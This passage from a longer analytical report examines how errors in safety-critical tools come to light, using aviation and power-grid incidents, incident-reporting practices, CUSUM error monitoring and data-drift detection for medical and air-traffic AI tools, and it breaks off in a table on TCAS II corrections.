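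Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their own conflict alert about two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but technicians had switched off the direct lines, and nobody answered once the lines were back. In the Zurich control room, at least one assistant sensed that the controller was annoyed as he dealt with the technicians. The assistants weren't trained to monitor traffic, and they avoided commenting on operational matters because some controllers thought assistants who did so were overstepping their role.

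BFU concluded that the visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, giving the controller ample time to separate the aircraft. The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The missing alert does not explain the accident by itself, because the Russian crew also followed the controller's instruction to descend while their onboard collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. BFU's list of causes includes the crew's descent and the night staffing, but not the loss of the visual alert.

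A concern can reach the regulator without changing how people work, as happened before the accident. In May 2001 the same controller, again working alone, had let two aircraft come too close. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but the scale was also unavailable in fallback mode on the night of the collision. Near misses during daytime work with a single controller had led the Swiss investigators and the regulator to question that practice. The company answered that it was common elsewhere, and made no objective assessment of the risk. The discussion was still going on when the aircraft collided.

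### The silent alarms in Ohio

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Its operators relied on software to alert them when a line failed or a voltage left its safe range. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how that software stopped working while the operators still trusted it.

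| Time | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived; the software stalled soon afterwards | Apparently nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals began to fail | Computer staff, from an automatic page |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped | Control room, which had no alarm for it |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server failed, then its backup | Computer staff, who did not tell the control room |
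| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines failed after touching trees | Control room, late and largely through phone calls |
| 15:08 | A restart seemed to succeed, but the alarms stayed frozen | Nobody realised that the alarms were still frozen |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff about the alarms | Both groups |

The computer staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. They worked on the problem for 48 minutes before someone from the control room told them that the alarms were not working. After the restart, their diagnostics showed that all the expected processes were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not phone the operators to ask whether alarms were coming in, which would have settled the question.

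The operators had clues too. Their screens sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three, and the pens on the paper charts drew flat lines. Outside callers described line failures that did not appear on the operators' displays. When the neighbouring utility called at 14:32, the operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant because it conflicted with a system he believed was working. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but he may have added it later, and nothing indicates that he mentioned the problem to anyone at the time.

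Once both groups knew, they discussed a complete restart of the system but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even fewer functions during the restart. They had less than half an hour before the failures began to spread across the region. FirstEnergy and the software's supplier worked out only that night, after the blackout, that a complete restart was the only available remedy. The alarm software had failed before, though not in this way.

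The regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide a second view of the grid, had a similar problem. An analyst there switched off the automatic trigger for a monitoring tool while correcting an error, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Largely because of this and a second data error, the tool was effectively out of service for almost four hours. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed overgrown trees and a failure to plan properly for low voltages, so working alarms would have given the operators a chance to act but might not have prevented the blackout.

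### What carries over to AI tools

Neither the Zurich alert nor the Ohio alarm system was AI, and both failed by losing a function rather than by making wrong recommendations. In each case someone knew that part of the system was out of service and only had to tell the operator. A suspicion about an AI tool has to travel from the operator to others, and usually nobody already knows whether it is right. A controller's feeling that eastbound times are off is easier to ignore than a technician's knowledge that a server is down. Since organisations have failed to pass on definite information like the technician's, they can probably fail to pass on a vague suspicion too.

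In both control rooms, operators took the absence of an alert to mean that nothing was wrong. The Ohio computer staff also assumed that a program was working correctly because it was running. Technicians could make the same mistake with a machine-learning tool that responds on time and passes every equipment check but makes wrong predictions. In both incidents, outsiders with their own instruments saw the trouble that the people in charge could not. An organisation that replaces several independent displays with one shared AI tool would lose some of that protection.

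A light showing that the alert was off would have helped in Zurich, and FirstEnergy's system could have been set up to raise an alarm when its alarms failed. But such indicators work only when software can detect its own breakdown, so they don't help when it treats wrong data as correct.

### Reporting schemes and why people stay silent

Formal reporting lets a suspicion reach safety staff even if a supervisor forgets to pass it on. Mandatory schemes require staff to report defined occurrences, such as a loss of separation. Voluntary schemes also accept concerns about equipment or procedures before anything has gone wrong, so a controller who only doubts a tool will often have to use one of these.

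In the United States, controllers can report through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. A committee with members from FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's oversight office reviews each report. Once the committee accepts it, the FAA cannot discipline the employee over the event, although the committee can recommend further training. This protection matters because a controller who reports a tool's bad recommendation must often admit that she followed it.

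Zurich had an internal reporting scheme in 2002, but some controllers suspected that the company would use reports to punish them. BFU found that the scheme did not work as a confidential way of identifying sources of error. By contrast, the NAS Safety Review Team concluded in 2023 that FAA air traffic staff felt able to report safety issues without fear of reprisal. The rollout of SMART, and the unproven allegations that the agency had punished staff for criticising it, came three years later.

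Protection from discipline doesn't stop managers from suppressing or relabelling reports. Managers at the radar facility for Dallas-Fort Worth misclassified 62 events as pilot deviations or non-events between November 2005 and July 2007, according to the trade publication AIN (2008). Of these, 52 were operational errors by controllers and 10 were less serious deviations. The facility misclassified 25 per cent of such events, compared with 3 per cent at other large radar facilities. Its managers received bonuses for low numbers of controller errors.

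The transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the FAA's regional and headquarters oversight had failed to uncover the practice, although the FAA had assured the inspector general in 2005 that it would not let errors go unreported. Later checks did not find the same practice throughout the system, so Dallas-Fort Worth may have been unusual. The case is still a serious warning for anyone who studies a tool through incident records, because an event filed under the wrong cause looks complete, and an analyst searching for controllers' errors, or for the tools that contributed to them, will miss it.

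A report takes time at the end of a tiring shift, and a controller who never heard what became of her last one may not file another. Reasons like these, rather than dishonesty, probably explain most under-reporting. The NAS Safety Review Team found that local staff were reporting and tracking fewer events, including near mid-air collisions and navigation anomalies, and linked this to shortages of staff and money. These shortages also kept operational staff from taking part in safety programmes, which made it harder to identify trends at their own facilities.

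### More reports or more errors

Electronic detection can find events that staff do not report. According to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013), the FAA had long used automatic systems to spot errors at its en route centres. Around 2010 it introduced the Traffic Analysis and Review Program, which detects losses of separation at other facilities, including airport towers. On 30 January 2012 the FAA brought in new reporting orders, along with this program, a central data repository and software for replaying events.

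Reported operational errors by controllers rose by more than 50 per cent between fiscal years 2009 and 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to its new voluntary and automatic reporting. The inspector general only partly agreed in the audit *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013).

Recorded losses of separation can rise by the same amount whether more losses occur or more of them are detected. Suppose 1,000 losses occur in one year and staff report 300 of them. The next year only 900 occur, but new software helps to identify 450. Recorded losses have risen by 50 per cent while actual losses have fallen by 10 per cent. The record would also show 450 if actual losses had risen to 1,500 and staff had still reported 30 per cent of them.

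To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs a group of events for which detection has stayed the same. Errors at the en route centres are one such group, since those centres already had automatic detection. If errors rise there too, the new software at other facilities can't be the whole reason, although more voluntary reporting might still contribute. The analyst could also run the new software on old radar recordings to see how many losses it would have found in the earlier year.

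Very serious events provide a further check, because people are more likely to notice them without software. Errors in which aircraft barely avoided a collision rose from 37 in fiscal year 2009 to 43 in 2010 and 55 in 2011. The increase makes a purely statistical explanation less convincing, but the numbers are small, and better detection may also have added some of these cases.

The best measure of under-reporting would be the share of electronically detected losses that staff had also reported, at the same facilities over the same period. The increase of more than 50 per cent does not measure this share, because it compares two years and combines voluntary with automatic reports. Even before the new software, in 2003, GAO's *Aviation Safety* concluded that it was very difficult to determine how complete the FAA's data on operational errors were.

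Software that detected every loss of separation between aircraft would still miss many of a decision-support tool's errors. If the tool gives bad advice and the controller corrects it in time, no separation is lost and the software records nothing. The controller's report may then be the only sign that the tool was wrong.

### Recording the tool's part

A report is useful to a developer only if it connects the event to the tool. The FAA's voluntary programme has sorted accepted reports into "Event" reports, for actual or possible losses of separation, and "Safety Problem" reports, for matters such as policies, procedures and equipment. A report of a bad recommendation that nearly caused a loss of separation belongs in both groups. If a reviewer treats it only as an event, the analysis may focus on what the controller did.

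It is unclear whether current reporting forms include a question about whether an AI tool contributed. A controller could mention the tool in a free-text box, but she may not know it was involved, as can happen with SMART's reroutes. A useful form would automatically attach the tool's version, its output at that moment and a link to its inputs, and leave the controller to explain what she saw and why she disagreed. Without that information, an investigator may be unable to determine the cause of an event. AIN reported in 2013 that the cause was classified as "unknown" in about half of controllers' reports of actual or potential losses of separation.

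Information about one event can also end up in separate systems. A GAO official testified that the FAA did not adequately coordinate its databases for controllers' voluntary reports, quality-assurance staff and automatically detected incidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. If a controller describes a strange recommendation in one database and radar software records the loss of separation in another, somebody has to match the two records by time and place. The FAA has since changed its tools, but auditors found data-sharing problems in another area of its safety work in March 2025. AIN's *U.S. DOT Audit Report Finds FAA Working To Improve Runway Safety* (2025) reports that they found gaps in the agency's data on runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway without permission) and difficulties in sharing those data.

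Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline operators and developers. The officer would be responsible for noticing when complaints had stopped arriving or the developer had not answered them. To do this, the officer would need access to the records. Even the FAA's oversight office did not always have such access. The NAS Safety Review Team found that the office needed the agreement of the air traffic organisation it oversees before it could gather information. According to Flying's *FAA Moves to Improve Controller Training, Safety Reporting*, the FAA responded that the office's reports would go to the agency's head. This puts the findings before someone with more authority, but does not by itself give the office access to more data.

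The review team also recommended a programme in which trained colleagues observe normal work, with the consent of the person observed and without recording names. Airlines already use such observations to find risks before they lead to an incident. In a control room, an observer might notice a workaround that the controller no longer thinks to report.

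## Finding errors in pooled records

Staff reports contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down. If a tool logs every recommendation, an analyst can also search for errors that nobody reported. But the log does not usually show which recommendations were wrong. The analyst has to establish that separately, and can often do so for only a small share of cases.

### What the log has to contain

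The table lists the entries an analyst needs, using the earlier example of a forecast that exaggerates the west wind.

| Entry | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the tool received them | Compare the forecast wind with the wind the aircraft met |
| Version of the software, model and settings | Check whether the errors began with an update |
| Output, including any alert | Find the predicted time for each flight |
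| Operator's first judgement, where one exists | See whether the tool changed her mind |
| Final decision, with the time and the reason | Separate refusals over the wind from refusals over staffing |
| Outcome | Calculate each flight's error and sort the flights by direction |

The log should keep the inputs exactly as the tool received them. If the analyst later reruns the tool with corrected wind data, its predictions will look better than the ones the controller saw. The log also has to cover cases where the tool raised no alert, because otherwise it will leave out the misses. A conflict probe may compare too many pairs of aircraft to log each one, but it can save the predicted trajectories so that the analyst can work out the pairs later.

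The operator has to record her first judgement before she sees the tool's advice, or the analyst won't have it. When an air traffic manager accepts a detour the tool suggested, her final decision alone doesn't show whether she agreed with it or never checked it. If she had first written down that she would hold the flights on the ground, the analyst knows that the tool changed her mind, and can count how often such changes were for the worse.

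Writing down a reason may also improve the decision. The control tower at Reagan National Airport required supervisors to log when and why they combined the helicopter controller's position with another one, but dropped the rule in 2023. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that without the rule supervisors were less likely to consider the risks of combining the positions. The record could also have helped safety staff check whether the tower was combining them appropriately. The board recommended a similar rule for every tower.

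Controllers may worry that managers will use a log of their overrides against them. One answer is to let a third party hold the data. In ASIAS, a US programme for sharing aviation safety data, the MITRE Corporation removes identifying details from what airlines and others submit, and then combines the data. Removing those details protects people but makes it harder for an analyst to ask a controller what she saw.

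### Establishing which outputs were wrong

To score an output, the analyst needs a reference outcome, a correct answer established independently of the tool. Sometimes later events supply it. For example, an aircraft's actual arrival time shows how far off the predicted time was. Later events are less helpful for scoring a conflict alert, because the analyst can't see what would have happened if the controller hadn't acted.

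In those cases the analyst can replay the traffic by extending the original tracks, as described earlier. She can also run the old and new versions of a tool on the same recorded inputs to see whether an update changed its answers, although this doesn't show which version is right.

Experts can review cases that neither method settles. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, they could review every conflict alert in the West African system because there were only about 300. But reviewing alerts can reveal only false alerts, because a conflict that the tool missed produces no alert to review.

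The analyst also has to decide what counts as correct. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, discuss models that predict whether a thyroid lump is cancerous. A model can score well against laboratory examination of the tissue and still do patients little good, because some of the cancers it finds would never have harmed them. Li and Wang also warn of partial verification, where only some cases have a reference outcome. Surgeons remove suspicious lumps more often than harmless-looking ones, so a dataset of patients with complete results may leave out the low-risk lumps, which matter most to doctors who want to avoid needless biopsies.

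Reviewing only the recommendations that operators overrode creates the same problem. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Operators override 300, including 60 of the wrong ones. Experts who review every override will find those 60 errors but none of the other 140, because operators accepted them. If the tool repeats an error that looks sensible each time, most instances of it will be among the 140.

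Now suppose the experts also review a random 500 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations. They should find about 7 wrong ones, which scales up to 7/500 × 9,700, or about 136. Adding the 60 errors that were overridden gives an estimated total of 196. The estimate is rough, since a count of 7 is compatible with a total between about 115 and 340. Without the random sample, they would have counted 60 errors and had no reason to suspect that there were more than three times as many.

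A sample of accepted recommendations still leaves out conflicts for which the tool gave no alert. To find those, the analyst has to sample traffic in which nothing seemed to happen. Nearly all of it is harmless, so she could examine a larger share of the pairs that passed closest to each other and a smaller share of the rest. If she knows each pair's chance of selection, she can still estimate how many conflicts the tool missed overall.

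### The cumulative-sum chart

People who score cases regularly need a rule for deciding when errors have become too frequent. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, lets them decide after every case. If they compared monthly error rates instead, a fault that began on the second of the month would go unexamined for four weeks.

The analyst first chooses an acceptable error rate, p₀, and a higher rate that she wants to detect, p₁. She then proceeds as follows:

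1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a wrong output, add ln(p₁/p₀). After a right one, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a negative number.
3. If the score has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the score has reached the alarm level, investigate. Otherwise, go on to the next case.

In symbols, the score after case t is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w)

where w is the amount from step 2. Resetting the score at zero stops the tool from building up credit. Without the reset, two good years would push the score so far down that a new fault would take a long time to bring it back up.

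With p₀ = 2 per cent and p₁ = 4 per cent, a wrong output adds 0.693 to the score and a right one subtracts 0.0206, so about 34 right outputs cancel one wrong one. At the old error rate of 2 per cent, there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate of 4 per cent, there are only 24, so the score tends to rise.

Suppose the alarm level is 4. Six wrong outputs in quick succession would be enough to reach it, but errors are usually further apart. At the doubled rate, the average change per case is

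0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079

and 4/0.0079 is about 500 scored cases. This simple calculation ignores the reset at zero, which shortens the wait. Allowing for it, the average is closer to 410.

The analyst can shorten the delay by lowering the alarm level, but will get more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for the same two error rates, allowing for the reset.

| Alarm level | Cases until the alarm, once the error rate has doubled | Cases between false alarms, if nothing has changed |
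|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 3,400 |
| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 540 | 29,000 |
| 8 | 910 | 600,000 |

Raising the alarm level by 1 delays detection by about 125 cases but makes false alarms about a third as frequent. The best level depends on how many cases people or software can score. If experts review 50 cases a day, a level of 4 gives an alarm about 8 days after the error rate doubles, and a false alarm about every 200 days. But if software can score all 800 recommendations that 40 desks handle in a shift, the same level gives a false alarm every 12 or 13 shifts. A level of 8 would then be better, because the alarm would still come after little more than one shift, and false alarms would be 750 shifts apart.

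The chart is slower to detect a change smaller than the one she designed it for. If the error rate rises only to 3 per cent, it takes more than twice as long to raise the alarm. Detection is much faster when she knows which flow to monitor. In the earlier example, where the error rate in a single flow rose from 2 to 20 per cent, a separate chart for that flow, with its own weights, would need about 13 of its cases. However, each additional chart adds false alarms.

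Analysts should base the acceptable error rate on what the operation can tolerate, not on the tool's error rate in its first months of service. If the wind forecast was already wrong when the tool went live, an analyst who used those months as a baseline would treat the fault as normal. The averages in the table also hold only if errors occur independently. Bad weather can cause several errors in one afternoon, so an alarm is a reason to look at the cases, not proof that the tool has changed.

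### Signals that don't need the right answer

Scoring takes time, and for some outputs the reference outcome arrives months later, so analysts can also look for signals they can read directly from the log.

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to investigate, particularly if the overrides cluster on one route or in one kind of weather. But operators also override sound advice that doesn't suit their working style, as the MAHALO experiment suggested, so the rate can rise when new staff arrive. It can also stay level while the tool gets worse, if operators check its advice less often. A falling rate is even harder to interpret, because it could mean better advice or less careful checking.

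Another method is to run a second model on the same cases and count the disagreements. If each model gives yes-or-no answers and is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they will disagree in 3.9 per cent of cases. If the first model's error rate doubles, disagreements rise to 5.8 per cent, and the analyst can see this before anyone has established the right answer in any case. Experts can then concentrate on the cases where the models differ.

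This works only if the models make different mistakes. Two trajectory predictors that use the same wind forecast will both be wrong about the eastbound flights, so the disagreement rate will not change. A cruder second model that gets its wind data from aircraft reports could be more useful than a sophisticated one that shares the first model's data.

The analyst can also monitor the inputs. Drift is a change over time in the data a tool receives or in how well it performs, and either can change without the other. A predictive model learns how inputs relate to outcomes. If the inputs change, for example because an airline brings in a new type of aircraft, the model may be less accurate on unfamiliar cases, or it may still perform well. If the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because pilots start descending later, the model will be wrong even though its inputs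 look the same as before. Input monitoring can detect only the first kind of change.

### Does a change in the inputs mean lost accuracy?

Researchers have tested this in medical imaging, where a hospital may buy a new scanner or start seeing different patients. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that assesses the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. A statistical test detected a change in the inputs when the researchers suddenly switched to images from another manufacturer's equipment, or from patients older or younger than those the model had learned from. The test also responded, more weakly, to images from the emergency department. The model was less accurate in all of these cases.

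The researchers had introduced those abrupt changes themselves, but the arrival of COVID-19 gave others a natural test. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* compared three ways of detecting drift, both when the disease began to appear in X-rays and under artificial changes. It found that monitoring a model's performance alone was not a good way to detect drift in its inputs. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and on patients' characteristics.

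*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) also used the pandemic. It dated the start of the drift to about 10 March 2020, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, and counted any period with a drift score above 10 as drifted. It described a high score as a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of changes in performance, meaning that the score was usually high when performance shifted but could also be high when performance was stable.

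Drift in the inputs works best as a trigger for further checks. A hospital could routinely score a small random sample of images, and a larger one whenever the inputs drift. Withdrawing a model because of drift alone would be a mistake. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that even harmless drift can be informative, because it helps to show how well the model performs on a new population.

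Finding no drift does not rule out an error that was present at release, because drift tests compare one period with another and are suited to faults that begin later. If the wind forecast has been 30 knots too high since the day the tool went live, today's inputs resemble last year's and no drift test will detect the error.

### Proposals for monitoring after release

*CheXstray* (2022) proposes a way to monitor a chest X-ray model before the correct diagnoses are known. The software compares recent cases with a reference set, using the data stored with each image, a compressed numerical description of the image, and the model's predicted probabilities. It then merges the differences into a single measure. Its developers also want to detect individual images unlike the model's training data, because a radiologist can set one such image aside, whereas a gradual change across all images may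 require somebody to retrain the model.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which tests a shared monitoring service in simulation, reviews several other methods. Roschewitz and colleagues detect changes in how a hospital takes its images by looking for changes in the pattern of a model's predictions. Prathapan and colleagues use cumulative-sum charts to track AI performance over time. Other researchers use these charts to identify unusual inputs.

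In a federated service, each hospital analyses its own patients' data and shares the results, so the records can stay at the hospital. Pooling the results helps small hospitals, which might otherwise wait months for enough cases to detect a change. It could also show whether a fault occurs everywhere or only where a particular scanner is in use. A simulation can show that the calculations work, but not whether hospitals would agree to take part or act on a warning.

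As Feng and colleagues studied, doctors' treatment can still hide whether a prediction was right, and a more sensitive drift score does not restore the missing outcomes.

### An automatic monitor in air traffic control

The European project AISA built software that checks another tool's outputs while air traffic controllers work. The system stores the traffic picture as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about aircraft, routes and airspace, and uses written rules to draw conclusions from it. It also includes a machine-learning module that predicts conflicts. According to CORDIS, the module is 70 per cent accurate, which is a good reason to check its predictions.

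*Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* (Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, 2022) explains how the monitor does this. The monitor compares the module's inputs with statistics from the module's training data, so it can flag a case unlike any in that data. It then tests the module's answer with simple calculations, which can show, for example, that a predicted conflict is implausible because the two aircraft are flying apart. It also tracks over time whether each prediction proves correct.

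The project's coordinator, Tomislav Radišić, says in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that the system reacted to outputs "that did not reflect reality", which controllers were at times unable to do. This is close to what supervisors of an AI tool would want from a monitor, but he gives no figures. Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) likewise report in *Deliverable 5.2* that the checks on the module's inputs and outputs were successful.

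*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) compares controllers' failures with the system's in the project's first experiment. Twenty licensed controllers worked simulated traffic at the Swiss air traffic company Skyguide. The analysis covered 20 of the exercises, which contained 78 conflicts. Controllers failed on 16 conflicts, with failure defined as the short-term conflict alert going off. The system failed on 10, because it did not recognise the conflict or predicted a safe distance. The researchers also scored 458 occasions for reactions to aircraft that were not following instructions. Controllers failed to correct the problem within 30 seconds on 18 of these, while the system missed none.

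The experiment compared how well people and software noticed events in the traffic, and did not count how many of the module's false outputs each caught. The comparison was also uneven, because the software only had to recognise a conflict, whereas the controllers had to deal with it before the alert went off. The controllers were also using an unfamiliar simulator, without a planning colleague or some of their usual safety nets. The 10 conflicts on which the system failed were errors by the module that the monitor checks.

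The monitor would probably not have found the fault in the wind forecast either. A wind that is exaggerated but still within the normal range is unlikely to stand out from the training data, and a simple calculation that uses the same faulty wind will agree with the module. Tracking predictions over time is more promising, provided someone sorts the results by direction. Tukarić and colleagues note that the rules for validating incoming data may catch only some faulty inputs.

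The project also gave controllers the system's observations as recorded voice messages, which helped them detect some conflicts earlier and solve them faster. But Häusler Hermann and colleagues judged the messages unsuitable because they distracted controllers and added to their workload, and Radišić explained that controllers expect only pilots to talk to them. A doubt about the module's general reliability does not need to interrupt anyone. A monitor could send it to safety staff, who can compare it with other cases.

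### Who reviews the records

In medicine, many of these methods are still proposals. According to *CheXstray*, the workarounds available in 2022 relied mainly on user feedback or on periodic audits in which experts labelled a selection of past cases. FAMOS mentions only a few recent reports about monitoring systems in use.

Automatic safety monitoring is already routine in US air traffic control, although the main system tracks aircraft, not advisory tools. The FAA's air traffic organisation uses software called Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) to assess encounters between aircraft continuously, and staff review those with the highest priority. To evaluate a decision-support tool this way, somebody would have to link each encounter to the tool's recommendations.

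The human part of this work has been less dependable than the software. In 2022 the FAA introduced a "barrier analysis review", in which staff examine individual encounters and pooled data to find where the risk is and what raises or lowers it. The FAA stopped the process after three months to revise it. When the NTSB completed its report on the Washington collision in January 2026, the revised version was in use only in limited areas, and the FAA had no date for introducing it nationwide.

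### The unused records before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. No AI tool was at fault, but the accident is relevant because the FAA already had records of the danger and did not act on them. The NTSB's probable cause included the failure to regularly review available data.

Price (2026) summarised the findings of the NTSB's safety data group in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. All the figures in the table are for encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

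| Record | What it counted | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Close calls | More than 18 a year |
| ARIA | Aircraft within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| PDARS, a second system that uses position data | Aircraft within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| PDARS | Aircraft within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

Even the encounters within 500 feet come to 67 a year, more than three times the number of reports. The two figures may not cover the same years, but the gap suggests that anyone relying on reports alone would have underestimated the problem. In the PDARS data, 49 per cent of helicopters on Route 4, the route involved, had also exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

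Some pooled data had a gap where the danger was greatest. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems instruct pilots to climb or descend, and ASIAS had used records of these instructions to find signs of risk near two bridges. The systems suppress the instructions at low altitude, so the data contained none closer to the airport. The systems do announce nearby traffic at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record those announcements for analysis. An analyst looking at a map of the instructions could easily have concluded that the final approach was safe.

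The tower controllers had recognised the danger without the databases. Their helicopter working group proposed moving Route 4 and marking hotspots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA did neither. If somebody had compared the proposal with the position data, each would have supported the other, because the controllers knew which route and runway to look at and the data could have shown how often aircraft came close there.

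NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls in recent years but that her board was the first to draw attention to them, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C.* (2026). This may be partly because of how the FAA decides what to examine. Its representatives told investigators that risk assessments begin when somebody changes the airspace system or when a safety issue already exists. A danger that grew on an unchanged route would not count as a change, and it might become an issue only once somebody had read the data. The NTSB also found that some staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues, which does not fit the more reassuring conclusion of the 2023 safety review.

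The Army knew even less, because it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data and its safety reporting system had no reports of near misses in the area. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

Bedford told the Senate that the FAA has since set up a safety management office that reports directly to its head, and used AI-enabled tools in its nationwide analysis of helicopter traffic. But in February 2026 Homendy complained that the agency had not developed a simple definition of a close call, though it was starting to evaluate its data, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. Without a definition, one analyst could report 390 encounters a month at an airport where another reported 5.6.

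## Who found the error in documented cases

The Washington records went largely unused, but people did find systematic errors in other cases, and published accounts show who found them, what data they used and how long the corrections took. Two of the systems, a low-altitude warning for controllers at Guam and a collision-avoidance system in airliners, ran on conventional software. The other two, a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients and one that reads mammograms, are AI tools.

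### The low-altitude warning at Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning alerts a controller when an aircraft descends too low or is about to. It is conventional software that compares radar data with a terrain map and the runway approach paths. The FAA installed it at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers thought many of its alerts were false, so in 1993 FAA technicians developed a version that suppressed every alert within 54 miles. The new version went into service in February 1995.

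This left only a ring one mile wide. As a share of the original area, the ring came to

(55² − 54²) / 55² = 109 / 3,025 = 3.6 per cent

so the warning no longer worked over 96.4 per cent of the area, including the airport and the hills around it.

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill at night about 3 miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and his colleagues' failure to monitor him. It lists the FAA's intentional suppression of the warning and poor management of the system as contributing factors.

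Investigators and FAA staff ran a simulation with the settings originally intended for Guam. In it, the warning went off at the radar facility 64 seconds before impact. The controller there would have had to tell the airport tower, which was by then responsible for the flight, and the tower would have had to tell the crew. Investigators concluded that 64 seconds was long enough for this. Some doubt remains, because the same controller did not notice a visual warning that appeared on another display 6 seconds before the crash. He had stopped monitoring the flight, though the rules required him to continue. But the suppressed warning would also have made a sound, which is harder to miss.

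Unlike the wrong wind forecast in the earlier example, this fault was known before the accident. Staff at Guam had proposed the suppression, the FAA's regional office had approved it as a temporary measure, and the agency's technical centre had written the software. After the accident the FAA could not explain the specific reason for the change.

The agency had several opportunities to end the temporary measure:

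- In July 1995, FAA inspectors evaluating the Guam facility noted that the warning was off. They recorded this as an "informational" item, which required no correction, because the FAA had no established policy on operating the system.
- That same month, the FAA reviewed Guam's settings as part of a check of 190 facilities. The NTSB had asked for this check after a crash at Dulles airport in 1994. The FAA reported afterwards that the protected zones around runways were correctly aligned at every site.
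- In April 1996, new software went into service at Guam with the same suppression.
- In April 1997, inspectors evaluated the facility again and did not mention the warning at all.

Inspectors found the fault in July 1995, two years before the accident, but nothing required anyone to act on it. The national check seems to have missed the fault because it measured whether zones were aligned with runways, and a zone can be perfectly aligned while the software suppresses every alert inside it.

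The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, after adjusting the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. Their original complaint was probably justified, but the FAA could have adjusted the settings from the start, which would have been a better remedy.

The accident also prompted the FAA to examine other sites. It tested 192 of these warning systems and reported that all but two worked properly. A further review, which included a survey of 138 staff, found that one tower and two radar facilities had entered heights above the ground where the software required heights above sea level. At an airport 300 feet above sea level, for example, a warning meant to sound 500 feet above the ground should be set to 800 feet. If someone enters 500, the warning stays silent until the aircraft is only 200 feet above the ground. A test of whether the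 system works may not reveal this mistake, because the software is correctly applying the setting it was given.

Accident investigators had been finding such errors one site at a time. In 1989, an airliner approaching Kansas City hit power cables inside an area where the warning was suppressed to reduce false alerts. At Dulles in 1994, the software placed a runway 700 feet from its actual position. Five months after the Guam crash, a small jet crashed near Houston, where the alert height was 100 feet instead of 402. In each case, investigators examined the settings because an aircraft had already hit something. Of the air traffic staff surveyed after the Guam crash, those without automation training said they knew little about the settings, so they would have struggled to notice a wrong one.

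### The collision-avoidance system TCAS II

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, is also conventional software. If two converging aircraft both have it, their units coordinate by data link and direct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Version 7.0, introduced in Europe in 2000, could fail to reverse its advice when the situation changed. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) explains how this happens:

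1. Two aircraft converge at the same altitude.
2. A controller notices late and tells the crew of aircraft A to descend.
3. TCAS tells A to climb and aircraft B to descend.
4. The crew of A follow the controller, so both aircraft descend together.
5. TCAS should now tell B to climb instead. But version 7.0 does not allow a reversal while the aircraft are manoeuvring at about the same height, so both keep descending.

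The designers had restricted reversals so that the software would determine the aircraft's relative positions before changing its advice. The restriction was sensible in general but blocked the reversal in the situation where the crews needed it.

A different fault was in the wording of a spoken advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but in many cases pilots did the opposite. It had replaced "Reduce climb, reduce climb" and the equivalent for a descent, because pilots sometimes understood only "climb".

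| Date | Step towards correction |
|---|---|
| Early 2000 | EUROCONTROL's analysts predict the reversal fault from simulations |
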